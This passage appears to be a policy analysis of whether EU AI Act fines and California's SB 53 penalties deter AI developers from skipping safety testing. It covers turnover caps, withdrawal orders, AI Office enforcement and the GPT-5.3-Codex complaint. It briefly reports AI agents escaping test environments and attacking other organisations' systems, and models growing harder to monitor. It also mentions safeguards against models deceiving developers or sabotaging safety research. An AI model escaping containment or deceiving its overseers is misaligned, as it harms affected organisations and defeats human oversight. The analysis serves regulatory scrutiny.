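| Anthropic, 2025 (at most $9 billion) | at most $270 million | at least 19% | at least 93% | no probability is enough |
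| Anthropic, 2026 (about $50 billion, projected) | $1.5 billion | 3% | 17% | 90% |
| Alphabet, 2025 ($403 billion) | $12.1 billion | 0.4% | 2% | 11% |

Alphabet has far more to lose than Anthropic from the same violation. A 2% chance of the maximum fine would outweigh the middle estimate of Alphabet's gain, while Anthropic, based on its 2025 turnover, would have to be almost certain of paying the maximum fine for it to outweigh its own. A turnover cap deters a diversified company best because it puts revenue unrelated to the race at risk.

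These percentages assume the maximum fine, which EU authorities rarely impose under other laws. If the fine were a tenth of the cap, the chance of punishment needed to deter each company would be ten times higher. At the middle estimate of $250 million, Alphabet would need to face a 21% chance of punishment to be deterred. Anthropic would not be deterred even if punishment were certain, because its fine would be $150 million at most, using its 2026 turnover.

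However, the gain from breaking European law may be smaller than the table assumes. The Act's duties apply when a provider places a model on the EU market, so a developer short of time can release the model elsewhere and finish testing before it launches in Europe. Breaking the law then earns it only the European part of the head start. If the EU brings in a fifth of revenue, the middle estimate of the gain falls from $250 million to $50 million, and the break-even probability against a $1.5 billion fine falls from 17% to about 3%.

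### Which year's turnover

The cap is based on revenue in the "preceding financial year", but Article 101 does not specify which event the year must precede. In competition cases, the EU courts have normally used the last full year before the Commission's decision. If they do the same here, slow enforcement would shrink or even reverse the lag. For example, if Anthropic broke the law in November 2026 and the Commission fined it in 2029, the cap would depend on revenue in 2028. Anthropic's target for that year is $190 billion to $200 billion, which would put the cap at almost $6 billion, or more than $4 billion after discounting at 10% a year for three years.

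If the relevant year were the one before the infringement, the cap would be $270 million or less, whenever the decision came. For a company growing this fast, the two readings differ by a factor of about twenty. The year before the decision seems more likely to apply, given the practice in competition law. But that reading makes the size of the threatened fine depend on the company's success, since a developer that fails before the decision will have little turnover on which to base a fine.

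### Whose turnover

The cap is 3% of "their" turnover, meaning the providers'. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, defines a provider as a natural or legal person that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. A corporate group consists of many legal persons, so if a conglomerate's model came from a subsidiary with €1 billion in revenue of its own, counting only that subsidiary would give a cap of €30 million.

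The wording gives some support to this narrow reading. Article 99, which covers fines for most other violations, refers to the turnover of an "undertaking", the EU competition law term for a whole economic unit, which can include a parent and its subsidiaries. Article 101 does not use the word. The July 2026 amendments gave the AI Office control over AI systems whose developer belongs to the "same undertaking" as the model's developer, so the legislators evidently knew how to refer to a group, but they left Article 101 as it was.

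The law firm Freshfields, in *EU AI Act unpacked #11*, describes the Act's fines as based on worldwide group turnover. This reading fits the requirement that fines be dissuasive, because otherwise a company could shrink its maximum fine by moving its models into a small subsidiary. The Court of Justice has also used group turnover to cap fines under the EU's privacy law, although that law explicitly mentions undertakings. The group reading is probably the better one, but a conglomerate facing a multibillion-euro fine would contest it.

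The answer matters less for Alphabet than for some other groups, because Google sells the Gemini models under its own name and accounts for nearly all of Alphabet's revenue. It matters most when a large company owns a separate AI laboratory that earns little from outside customers.

### Orders to change or withdraw a model

Under Article 92, the European Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Its procedural rules allow it to demand access to source code, the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and anything the provider's own employees can use. It can also require the provider to switch off logging so that the company cannot see what the evaluators are testing. A developer that reported better results than it had obtained would risk having the tests repeated.

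Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can request measures to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about it. It can also request that a provider restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Before the Commission requests a measure, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider, who can offer commitments that the Commission can then make binding.

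Article 93 allows the Commission to request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation and the EU representatives that foreign providers must appoint, but it does not mention Article 55, which covers testing. If a provider skipped a test, the Commission would apparently have to evaluate the model and find a serious risk before requesting measures, or else use its power to restrict or withdraw the model. A recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* lists restriction, withdrawal and recall among the ways to enforce the Act's obligations, which suggests that the Commission could use them without first proving a systemic risk.

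In urgent cases, the procedural rules let the Commission order interim measures before it opens proceedings, which can include keeping a model off the market. There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, and the evidence must point at first sight to an infringement. An interim order could take away a developer's head start while it is still useful, whereas a fine comes years later. The median lead among developers lasts about seven weeks, so even a short block could eliminate the gain in Europe from releasing first.

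A provider might challenge such an order, since Article 101 requires the Commission to set out only detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards, and it is debatable whether these include a power to block a model. It is also doubtful that the Commission could use the power before a release, because Article 2 excludes research, testing and development from the Act until a model is on the market, although Stan's article describes the Commission as able to evaluate models before release. The power has a stronger legal basis once the model is on the market.

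### Why losing Europe may cost more than the fine

An order to withdraw adds W, the loss from withdrawing the product, to the expected penalty. Suppose again that the EU brings in a fifth of Anthropic's revenue. At the unaudited $81 billion run rate that Anthropic reported for 31 October 2026, that is about $310 million a week, or $125 million in profit at 40 cents per dollar of revenue. If Anthropic lost all its European sales, the lost profit would exceed a $270 million fine within three weeks and reach the $1.5 billion cap in twelve.

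This is the extreme case, because Anthropic could keep selling its older models. If it kept half of its European revenue, an order would have to last about twenty-four weeks, rather than twelve, to cost as much as the largest possible fine on 2026 turnover. Rivals would also have that time to win over its customers.

Alphabet, by contrast, would probably lose far less by withdrawing a Gemini model from Europe than by paying a $12.1 billion fine, because it could continue to sell search advertising there. The fine is therefore the stronger threat to a conglomerate, while a specialised laboratory has more to lose from withdrawal.

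If a provider refuses to withdraw a model, the Act's sanction is another fine under Article 101, with the same cap. A company willing to pay could in theory keep selling for a while, though few business customers would want to build on a model that the Commission had ordered off the market. Withdrawing an open model also has little effect once people have downloaded it, because the provider cannot delete their copies.

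The July 2026 amendments created a stronger tool for AI systems, the products built on models. When the same company, or another part of the same undertaking, makes both the model and the system, as with most chatbots from the leading developers, the AI Office can impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day the company defies certain orders. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, that is about $6.8 million a day. For models, Article 101 mentions periodic penalties among the factors that set the amount of a fine but explicitly empowers the Commission only to impose fines, so the EU's power to penalize a company daily is clearer for a chatbot than for the model inside it.

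### Keeping a model out of Europe

A provider can avoid Articles 53 and 55 for a new model by not offering it in the EU. Companies have kept AI products out of Europe several times, though mostly because of other laws:

- Google opened its chatbot Bard to about 180 countries in May 2023 but not to the EU, where it arrived in July, after the Irish privacy regulator had asked for more information.
- Apple announced in June 2024 that it would hold back its Apple Intelligence features because of the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large platforms. They reached European iPhones in spring 2025.
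- Meta told the news outlet Axios in July 2024 that it would not release its next multimodal models, which process images as well as text, in the EU, because the regulatory environment was unpredictable. The licence for Llama 3.2 that September denied rights to those models to people living in the EU and companies based there.
- OpenAI launched its video generator Sora in the United States in December 2024 and in the EU at the end of February 2025.

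None of these companies was avoiding a fine under Article 101, which did not yet apply, but their delays give an idea of the burden of withholding a product. Google and OpenAI launched in the EU two to three months after launching elsewhere, and Apple about five months after. A delay of a few weeks to finish testing would be shorter than any of these, so the companies could evidently bear it.

A case in Italy gives rough evidence of how a company responds when a regulator removes a product already on sale. At the end of March 2023, the Italian privacy authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. It restored the service four weeks later, after making changes to satisfy the regulator. This suggests that a company will change a product to get back into even one national market. However, OpenAI was much smaller then, and the changes concerned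 privacy notices and age checks, which cost far less than delaying a new model.

A developer's threat to withhold a model from the EU is weaker than it looks, because staying out would leave European customers to its rivals, and Anthropic's customers can switch easily. A company with a clear lead could make this threat more credibly, since European businesses would press the Commission to let the model in. The Commission might then accept a commitment instead of imposing a fine.

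Withholding models from the EU also limits how far the Act can slow the race to release. A developer can rush a model out in the United States, then test it properly for Europe and comply fully with Article 55, while the model is already in use everywhere else. The Act covers AI systems abroad when people use their output in the EU, but its duties on models apply only to those placed on the EU market. Withholding a model does not always keep Europeans from using it, since Meta's licence allowed them to use products that contained the restricted models. A cyberattack carried out with a model sold only in America could still hit a European hospital, and Article 55 would not have required anyone to test that model first.

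## The European AI Office's first months of enforcement

The EU's largest possible fine could outweigh the gain from a two-week head start, but only if the provider thinks a fine is likely. That depends on the European AI Office, which has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. By early December it had sent two rounds of questions, and the Commission had announced no formal proceeding, order or fine against a model provider.

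### The first requests for information

Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August. Mondaq gives 29 August, but that must be wrong, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* quoted Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president for technology, on 26 August as saying that the requests had gone out that week.

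The Office sent one set of requests, on safety, to about ten developers of the most advanced models. It asked how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. It also enclosed guidance on carrying out outside evaluations, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Virkkunen confirmed in October that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among the recipients.

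The other set concerned copyright and went to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Euractiv counted more than 30 of them, while Virkkunen later said there were about 20. Her figures for the two sets add up to about 30, so Euractiv's number may be the total for both.

### What a "simple" request demands

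The letters were titled "Simple request for information", which could mislead a company about its duties. For AI systems, as opposed to models, the AI Act distinguishes simple requests from requests made by formal decision. According to Mondaq, a company may ignore a simple request about a system, but it risks a fine if it gives the Office a misleading answer.

Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, a provider "shall supply" the information the Commission requests about a model, and the Commission can fine it under Article 101 for failing to do so. According to Euractiv, a company that doesn't answer gets a second request before it faces a fine, which gives it more time. A company that skipped a test would have the most reason to stay silent, because the Commission would probably consider an unanswered request less serious than an untested model and impose a smaller fine. The AI Office could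 respond by evaluating the model itself.

A misleading answer is riskier because, although the maximum fine is the same, a false written statement helps prove the intent or negligence that a fine requires.

### The answers and the second round

On 9 November, Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists that every company had answered and that the Office was analysing the replies (DN, *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*). Three days earlier, the Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their AI agents had escaped from test environments and entered other organisations' systems. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe, which models were involved and what the companies had changed since. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming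 harder to monitor.

Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office found these insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*, citing Euronews). So more than three months after the July attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, the Office was still trying to establish how many such incidents had happened. At this pace, a developer could gain and lose a typical seven-week lead twice before the Office had the basic facts.

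Euronews called the inquiry an investigation, but the Commission does not seem to have opened a formal one. The Commission must open proceedings before it can impose a fine. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen said on 9 November that the first steps are always requests for information and that opening investigations was "also possible".

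The Office may also lack the legal power to punish these incidents. Lawyers cited by Constantin argue that the Act's exemption for research and testing covers the escapes. The argument is weaker when the escaped model is already on sale, because its provider then has a continuing duty to protect it and limit its risks. If the lawyers are right about unreleased models, the Office cannot fine a provider when one escapes during testing, however many staff the Office has.

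### Staff, money and expertise

In June 2026 the AI Office had 140 staff, of whom 40 worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. That is about four for each of the ten developers that received safety questions. They have to cover at least the five kinds of systemic risk listed in 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, a copy of the Commission's press release: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents; loss of control; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and threats to fundamental rights. That leaves less than one person for each combination of developer and risk.

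A member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the AI Act argued in European Business Review that two of the Office's units should together have more than 200 staff, which is more than the whole Office had in June.

If each of the 40 safety staff costs €200,000 a year including overheads, which is a guess, together they cost €8 million a year, or roughly $9 million. Anthropic booked about that much revenue every 70 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The Commission also buys outside expertise, and in 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with assessing models' risks.

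Hiring is difficult because the Office competes for staff with the companies it supervises. It recruited its first technology specialists as contract agents, whose basic pay is usually well under €100,000 a year. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee, across a workforce of about 4,000. Some experts will accept far less money to work for a regulator, but the Office is unlikely to attract many of the people who run dangerous-capability tests for the leading companies.

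Independent experts fill part of the gap. On 1 June, the Commission appointed a scientific panel of 60 people with experience in frontier AI, engineering and technical auditing (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). Members serve for two years, and most work in academia, so they can give the Office only part of their time. The panel can ask the Commission to request information from a company. It held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October. Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, advises the Office on testing. The EU's cybersecurity agency also helps, and Anthropic has offered the agency access to its Mythos model.

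The Commission is also building secure environments where it can test advanced models itself, etailment reported in September, citing the German news site Heise. These could help more than extra lawyers would, because the Office now depends largely on results that the companies supply.

*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) describes three channels through which people outside the Office can report violations. Anyone can file a complaint, companies that build on a model can complain about its provider, and people who work with a provider can use a confidential whistleblower tool. These companies are well placed to notice missing documentation, but they cannot see how a developer tested whether its model could help someone make bioweapons. Employees involved in the testing can, but many of them work in the United States, where EU rules against retaliation may not protect them.

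### The odds for a missing document and for a bad test

The table gives estimates of p, the probability of a fine, for two violations, calculated by multiplying the chances of each step from detection to appeal. The numbers are judgements because the Commission has not yet decided any case.

| | Training-data summary still missing after two requests | Badly done capability evaluation |
|---|---|---|
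| Someone notices | 95% | 20% |
| The Office proves it | 95% | 50% |
| The Commission imposes a fine | 50% | 40% |
| The fine survives appeal | 90% | 70% |
| Combined probability, p | about 41% | about 3% |

A missing summary is easy to notice because the law requires providers to publish one. The Office can check its own submission platform for documents that providers send privately. Proof is also simple, because the Office only has to show that a document was not filed.

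The 41% applies only to a company that keeps refusing. A company that files when asked has almost nothing to fear, judging by the first requests, in which late companies received a letter and a deadline. A company is more likely to withhold the summary to avoid giving copyright holders evidence for a lawsuit than to release its model sooner.

A bad capability evaluation can save weeks and is much harder to detect. Suppose a model can complete a dangerous task in one attempt out of ten. A tester who tries five times has a 59% chance of seeing no successes, while one who tries fifty times has about a 0.5% chance. If the careless tester sees none, they can truthfully report that the model failed every time, which is also what they would report for a safe model.

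To show that the test was inadequate, the Office would have to run a better one. It would need access to the model, computing power, specialists in the particular danger and enough time. Virkkunen said in October that advanced models are becoming harder to evaluate and that evaluating them properly takes talent and time. Even if the Office found the dangerous ability, the provider could say that the better method was not yet state of the art at the time of its own test. It might also blame the Office's extra prompting and tools for the result.

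The guidance that the Office sent with its requests makes it harder for a developer to claim that it did not know what a good outside evaluation involves. The questions about evaluators' access also help, because they cover a part of a test's quality that can be checked against documents. Contracts and emails would show whether an evaluator had three days or three weeks, and whether it could test the model with its safeguards switched off.

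The maximum fine on Anthropic's projected 2026 turnover is $1.5 billion. At a 3% chance of punishment, the expected fine is about $42 million, less than the low estimate of $50 million for the value of a two-week worldwide head start. If only the European part of the head start is at stake, and that part is a fifth of the total, the low estimate falls to $10 million and the middle one to $50 million. The expected fine would then exceed the low estimate but not the middle one. If the fine were a tenth of the maximum, the expected fine would exceed neither.

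With the same 3% chance of its maximum fine, $12.1 billion, Alphabet would face an expected fine of about $340 million, more than the middle estimate of its worldwide gain.

Working test environments would make bad evaluations easier to notice and prove. If they raised the chance of noticing one from 20% to 50% and the chance of proving it from 50% to 70%, the probability of a fine, p, would rise to about 10%. With the maximum fine, Anthropic's expected penalty would then be about $150 million, three times the middle estimate of its European gain.

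### Caution or weakness

The Commission presents its first months as the normal start of enforcement. It used its new powers within about three weeks, and all the companies replied. In September, a spokesman said that the Act would be fully enforced and that it was high time providers got their most advanced models under control, according to etailment. An official told Tech Policy Press that the Office wanted to maintain a "constructive dialogue" with providers. Dialogue has practical advantages, since a company that expects to work with the Office for years may disclose more in conversation than in litigation.

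Four months is also too short to conclude that the Commission will never fine anyone. Before imposing a fine, it must gather evidence and hear the provider, and one imposed this quickly would be more likely to be overturned on appeal.

Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post, and urged the Office to use its powers more actively. Virkkunen has since said that OpenAI and Anthropic did report incidents to the Office, though it is unclear whether OpenAI's report came before its blog post. Virkkunen conceded that the Office sometimes learns of incidents from the press, and that companies do not always know what their agents are doing. A duty to report incidents does not help the regulator when the company has not noticed them.

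In November, three AI policy organisations, the Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, asked EU leaders in an open letter to follow the information requests with the full range of enforcement measures, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. Uuk reports that they also wanted the EU to build the capacity to check providers' claims about evaluation results and computing power, because the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. The request for verification capacity addresses the Office's weakest point. A fine for late paperwork would show that the Commission is willing to punish, but developers would learn little from it about their chances of getting away with a bad test.

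cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports Virkkunen's warning that competitive pressure may lead companies to release products they have not tested enough. She added that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. The Commission has not yet ordered any company to keep a model off the market on those grounds.

Pressure from the United States could make the AI Office reluctant to pursue fines. Large EU antitrust fines on American technology companies have angered President Donald Trump (Fortune, 2026). The Centre for Future Generations' *Enforcement spotlight* (2025) found that pressure through trade negotiations was changing the EU's priorities in enforcing its digital laws. In September 2025 the Commission postponed a fine on Google's advertising business after its trade commissioner objected, according to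 press reports at the time.

The Commission then imposed that €2.95 billion fine within days, and Trump threatened new tariffs. In July 2026 it fined Google another €890 million under the Digital Markets Act. American pressure has therefore delayed at least one fine but has not stopped the Commission from fining American companies.

No public evidence shows that trade pressure has held back a case under the AI Act. If it did, it would lower the chance that the Commission imposes a fine once it has proof. Cutting that chance from 40% to 20% would lower p for a bad evaluation from about 3% to 1.4%. Deterrence would weaken even if the companies won no concession in Brussels, as long as they believed that officials would hesitate to fine them.

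## California's SB 53 and the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

The EU's fines are large but unlikely to be imposed, while California's is so small that a developer could still profit even if it were certain to pay. In February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating it. The dispute was over the meaning of a document that OpenAI had written.

### What the law penalises

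Section 22757.15 of California's Business and Professions Code, which Public.Law reproduces, sets a civil penalty for a large frontier developer that:

- fails to publish or send a document the law requires, or produces one that does not comply;
- makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about how it follows its framework;
- fails to report a critical safety incident;
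- fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework.

Penalties under SB 53 depend on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million each. Only the Attorney General can sue, so rivals, customers and safety groups can publicise a breach but cannot take it to court, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

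The penalty clause covers only large developers. A company with $500 million or less in annual revenue that trains a frontier model must still publish a short transparency report and report incidents, but it faces no penalty under this section for failing to do so. The gap mattered little when the law passed, because only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI met both the revenue and the computing thresholds, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025). It would matter for a start-up with billions of dollars in investment and few sales, which has more reason than most to risk an early release.

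SB 53 penalizes missing documents, false statements and broken promises, but not causing a catastrophe. The $1 million cap limits what a developer owes the state for those violations, and victims' families could still sue for damages under ordinary law. San Francisco Public Press divided the cap by the 50 deaths in the law's definition of a catastrophe to get $20,000 per life, which is a little unfair because the cap doesn't limit those damages.

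### How the bill shrank

SB 53 was State Senator Scott Wiener's second attempt to regulate frontier models. His first bill, SB 1047, would have fined a developer up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train a model, and up to 30% for a repeat offence, if the model caused death, injury or property damage or posed an imminent risk to public safety. For a model trained with $500 million of computing, the maximum would have been $50 million for a first offence and $150 million for a repeat. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which they wrote in response, recommended the "trust but verify" approach that SB 53 follows.

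The new bill was strongest in July 2025. Amendments at the end of August and on 5 September weakened it in several ways. *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 11 September, describes the main changes, as does San Francisco Public Press' reporting.

| Provision | Earlier draft | Law as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million, in tiers | $1 million |
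| Revenue of a "large" developer | over $100 million | over $500 million |
| Independent audits | from 2030 | none |
| Theft or alteration of a model's weights | reportable if it could lead to safety risks | reportable only if it causes death or injury |
| False statements | banned | banned, unless made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances |
| Assessments of risks from internal use | public | confidential summaries to the state |
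| Contractors who blow the whistle | protected | not protected |

Wiener's office told San Francisco Public Press that the changes came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Wiener said a few days after the vote that he could not recall many of the details. The Assembly passed the final bill 57 to 7, and the Senate passed it 29 to 8.

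The tenfold cut in the maximum penalty probably weakened deterrence less than the other changes did. Even a developer certain to pay the earlier maximum of $10 million would have gained from a two-week head start, which was worth $50 million at the low estimate. The state now has no regular way to detect a breach. The audits would have made detection more likely, although they would not have begun for another four years.

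Under the narrower list, three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, an official of the Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local.

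The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations thought the amended bill was still too harsh. They called a $1 million penalty excessive for what might be a paperwork error, and they wanted a right to cure, which would give a company at least 60 days to fix a violation without paying. The legislature did not add one. A right to cure would have strengthened the incentive to release first, because a developer could have released a model early, waited for a complaint and finished its safety work in the 60 days. By the end of that period, a typical seven-week lead would have been over.

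### What counts as one violation

OpenAI's unaudited annualized revenue was about $50 billion in September 2026, so it brought in $1 million about every ten and a half minutes. Investors mistakenly believed at the time that annualized revenue was $70 billion, which would have meant $1 million every seven and a half minutes. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February, its annualized revenue was above the $20 billion it had reported for the end of 2025, so $1 million was at most 26 minutes of revenue.

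The total fine depends on how many violations a court finds, and SB 53 does not define a violation. Suppose that a developer releases a model without safeguards that its framework requires. Its transparency report wrongly describes the framework as fulfilled, and a spokesperson repeats the claim. The maximum penalty could be any of these:

| What the court counts | Violations | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
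| The release as a whole | 1 | $1 million |
| The broken framework, the faulty report and the false statement | 3 | $3 million |
| Each day of a two-week head start | 14 | $14 million |
| Each day on sale for six months | about 180 | about $180 million |

California courts have sometimes counted one violation per victim or per misleading message when they apply the state's consumer protection laws, which can turn a small penalty into a very large one. A missing safeguard has no obvious victims or messages to count. The days without the safeguard would be easier to count, but section 22757.15 mentions the severity of a violation and not its duration, so a developer would have a fair argument against counting them.

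Even if penalties were counted daily, a short head start would still be profitable. On the low estimate, two weeks are worth $50 million, or about $3.6 million a day, while the penalty could grow by at most $1 million a day. A developer that released two weeks early and then added the safeguards would pay at most $14 million and keep at least $36 million. The fine could exceed the gain only if the developer left the safeguards out for more than 50 days and the Attorney General won the maximum for every one of them.

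### The accusation against OpenAI

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. According to the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, it was the first to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which classifies models by risk and sets out the safeguards for each level. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the accusation and OpenAI's reply.

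The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, pointed out that OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for models with high cyber risk. These are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The group said OpenAI appeared to have released GPT-5.3-Codex without them. That would violate state law, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks.

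OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". In the safety report released with the model, OpenAI had said that the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred together with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy and so did not need the safeguards.

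Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before releasing the model. It also doubted the claim about autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

If high cyber risk alone triggers the safeguards, OpenAI's own classification of the model is enough to show a violation, assuming that the safeguards were in fact missing. If autonomy is also required, someone has to measure it, and OpenAI says that it has no definitive way to do so. It relied on proxy tests, which measure something related to autonomy, and on the judgement of its own experts, including an internal safety advisory group. OpenAI wrote and interpreted the rule, designed the test for whether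 it applied, and judged the result.

It is hard to predict which reading a court would choose. Courts usually read an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, which would hurt OpenAI. But a framework is not a contract, and courts often interpret penalty laws in the defendant's favour. The good-faith defence probably would not settle the matter either. It protects OpenAI's public statements about its compliance if they were honest and reasonable, but section 22757.15 has no such exception for a developer that fails to follow its framework, so on the text of the law an honest misreading would still be a violation.

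A representative of the Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. No enforcement action over GPT-5.3-Codex had become public by early December 2026. The office may have looked into the accusation and found nothing, or it may still be looking. It started with limited technical expertise. In late 2025, Attorney General Rob Bonta was still planning to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025).

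The Midas Project identified the alleged violation from documents that OpenAI had published, so the state spent nothing on detection, which is usually the hardest step in a case about safety testing. If there were then a 30% chance that the Attorney General would sue and a 50% chance that a court would accept the group's reading, the probability of a penalty would be 15%. The expected penalty for a single violation would be $150,000, or about four minutes of OpenAI's revenue at the time.

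The gain from releasing sooner is harder to estimate because nobody outside OpenAI knows how long the safeguards would have taken to build. Under the low estimate's assumptions, OpenAI's growth in 2026 made a two-week head start worth about $46 million, roughly 300 times the expected penalty. No public evidence shows that OpenAI left out the safeguards to save time, but it had a reason to hurry because the release was part of an effort to regain the lead in AI coding.

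### A developer that writes its own rule

Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, called the alleged breach embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. He said a company must adopt a safety plan of its choice, be honest about it, change it when necessary and not violate it. A developer can make compliance with such a law easier by adopting a plan that is difficult to violate.

Suppose a developer is choosing between two versions of a clause. In one, it promises not to release a model with high cyber risk until three named safeguards are working. In the other, it promises to apply safeguards appropriate to the risk. If it later releases a model without the three safeguards, the state might have a 40% chance of winning a penalty under the precise clause and a 5% chance under the vague one. If the penalty is the $1 million maximum, the vague clause lowers the expected penalty from $400,000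 to $50,000. That saving is trivial compared with the value of a head start, but vague wording costs nothing, and most company lawyers would recommend it anyway.

The incentive to be vague grows with the size of the fine. If the maximum were $1.5 billion, the EU's cap for Anthropic based on its projected 2026 turnover, the same change of wording would reduce the expected penalty from $600 million to $75 million. Raising California's cap alone could therefore leave the state with large fines for breaking commitments that require little. The EU partly avoids this because Article 55 requires state-of-the-art evaluations whatever a provider has promised. SB 53 has no equivalent minimum.

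SB 53 also lets developers change clauses in their frameworks that have become inconvenient, as long as they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. OpenAI could apparently have added the autonomy condition on the morning of the release and published its justification in March. Some frameworks also let a developer relax its safeguards if rivals release comparable models without them.

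The law puts some limits on how vague a framework can be. It lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, including capability thresholds, the security of model weights and the use of outside evaluators. The Attorney General could argue that a framework with nothing definite on one of these subjects does not comply. Nobody knows how much detail a court would require, because the law sets no standard. A developer that deletes a firm commitment must also publish a justification, which customers, employees and journalists can read.

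The disputed version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025, months before SB 53 passed, so its ambiguity was probably an accident of drafting. The case therefore does not show that the law made any developer's promises vaguer, but it does show that ambiguity is useful to the company that wrote it. Developers that watched the case had a strong reason to remove from their own frameworks any clause as firm as the one the Midas Project thought it had found.

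### Whether a small fine can work

*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, criticised the law for lacking a systematic way to verify compliance. It predicted that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. The first public accusation arose in nearly this way, from a watchdog's claim and a Fortune article. Critics can therefore argue that a developer is unlikely to be fined, and that the cap on penalties makes any fine too small to matter to it.

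Even some people who wanted a stricter law think a low fine is better than none. Alexandra Tsalidis, a policy researcher at the Future of Life Institute, told San Francisco Public Press that technology companies think in transactional terms and would have no reason to comply without a financial penalty. Even a small penalty makes it illegal for a company to break its promise, and its lawyers, insurers and directors treat breaking the law differently from breaking a promise. That may matter more than the $1 million fine, though it doesn't help a regulator facing a company that has decided to take the risk.

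Defenders of the law mostly present it as a way to gather evidence, rather than claiming that the fine deters. Singer and colleagues, in their Carnegie report on "trust but verify", describe an evidence dilemma in which governments that regulate early may lock in bad rules and governments that wait may act too late. They see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for better laws. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, another of the bill's sponsors, called it "evidence-generating policy". *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, takes a similar view and calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

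Three contributors to the Carnegie report have since taken jobs related to its subject, at Anthropic, at OpenAI and at the California office that receives the incident reports. Their argument should be judged on its merits, but they have a stake in assessments of how well the law works.

Anthropic supported the bill with a different argument. In its letter to the legislature, it warned that without SB 53, developers of increasingly powerful models could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. If every developer has to disclose, none gains by disclosing less than its rivals. A disclosure requirement could work this way with a small fine, provided that developers follow the law for other reasons and expect their rivals to do so too.

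### What disclosure achieved

Disclosure worked quickly after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. Within five days, outsiders had compared two of the company's documents, found an apparent mismatch and pushed OpenAI to explain itself publicly. Regulators in other fields often take years to reach that point.

SB 53 only partly explains why the mismatch became public. Anthropic's letter named OpenAI among the companies that published safety frameworks before the law required them, and OpenAI had long issued safety reports with its models, so the Midas Project could have made the same comparison a year earlier. SB 53 made it possible that the mismatch was illegal, which probably helped it get news coverage.

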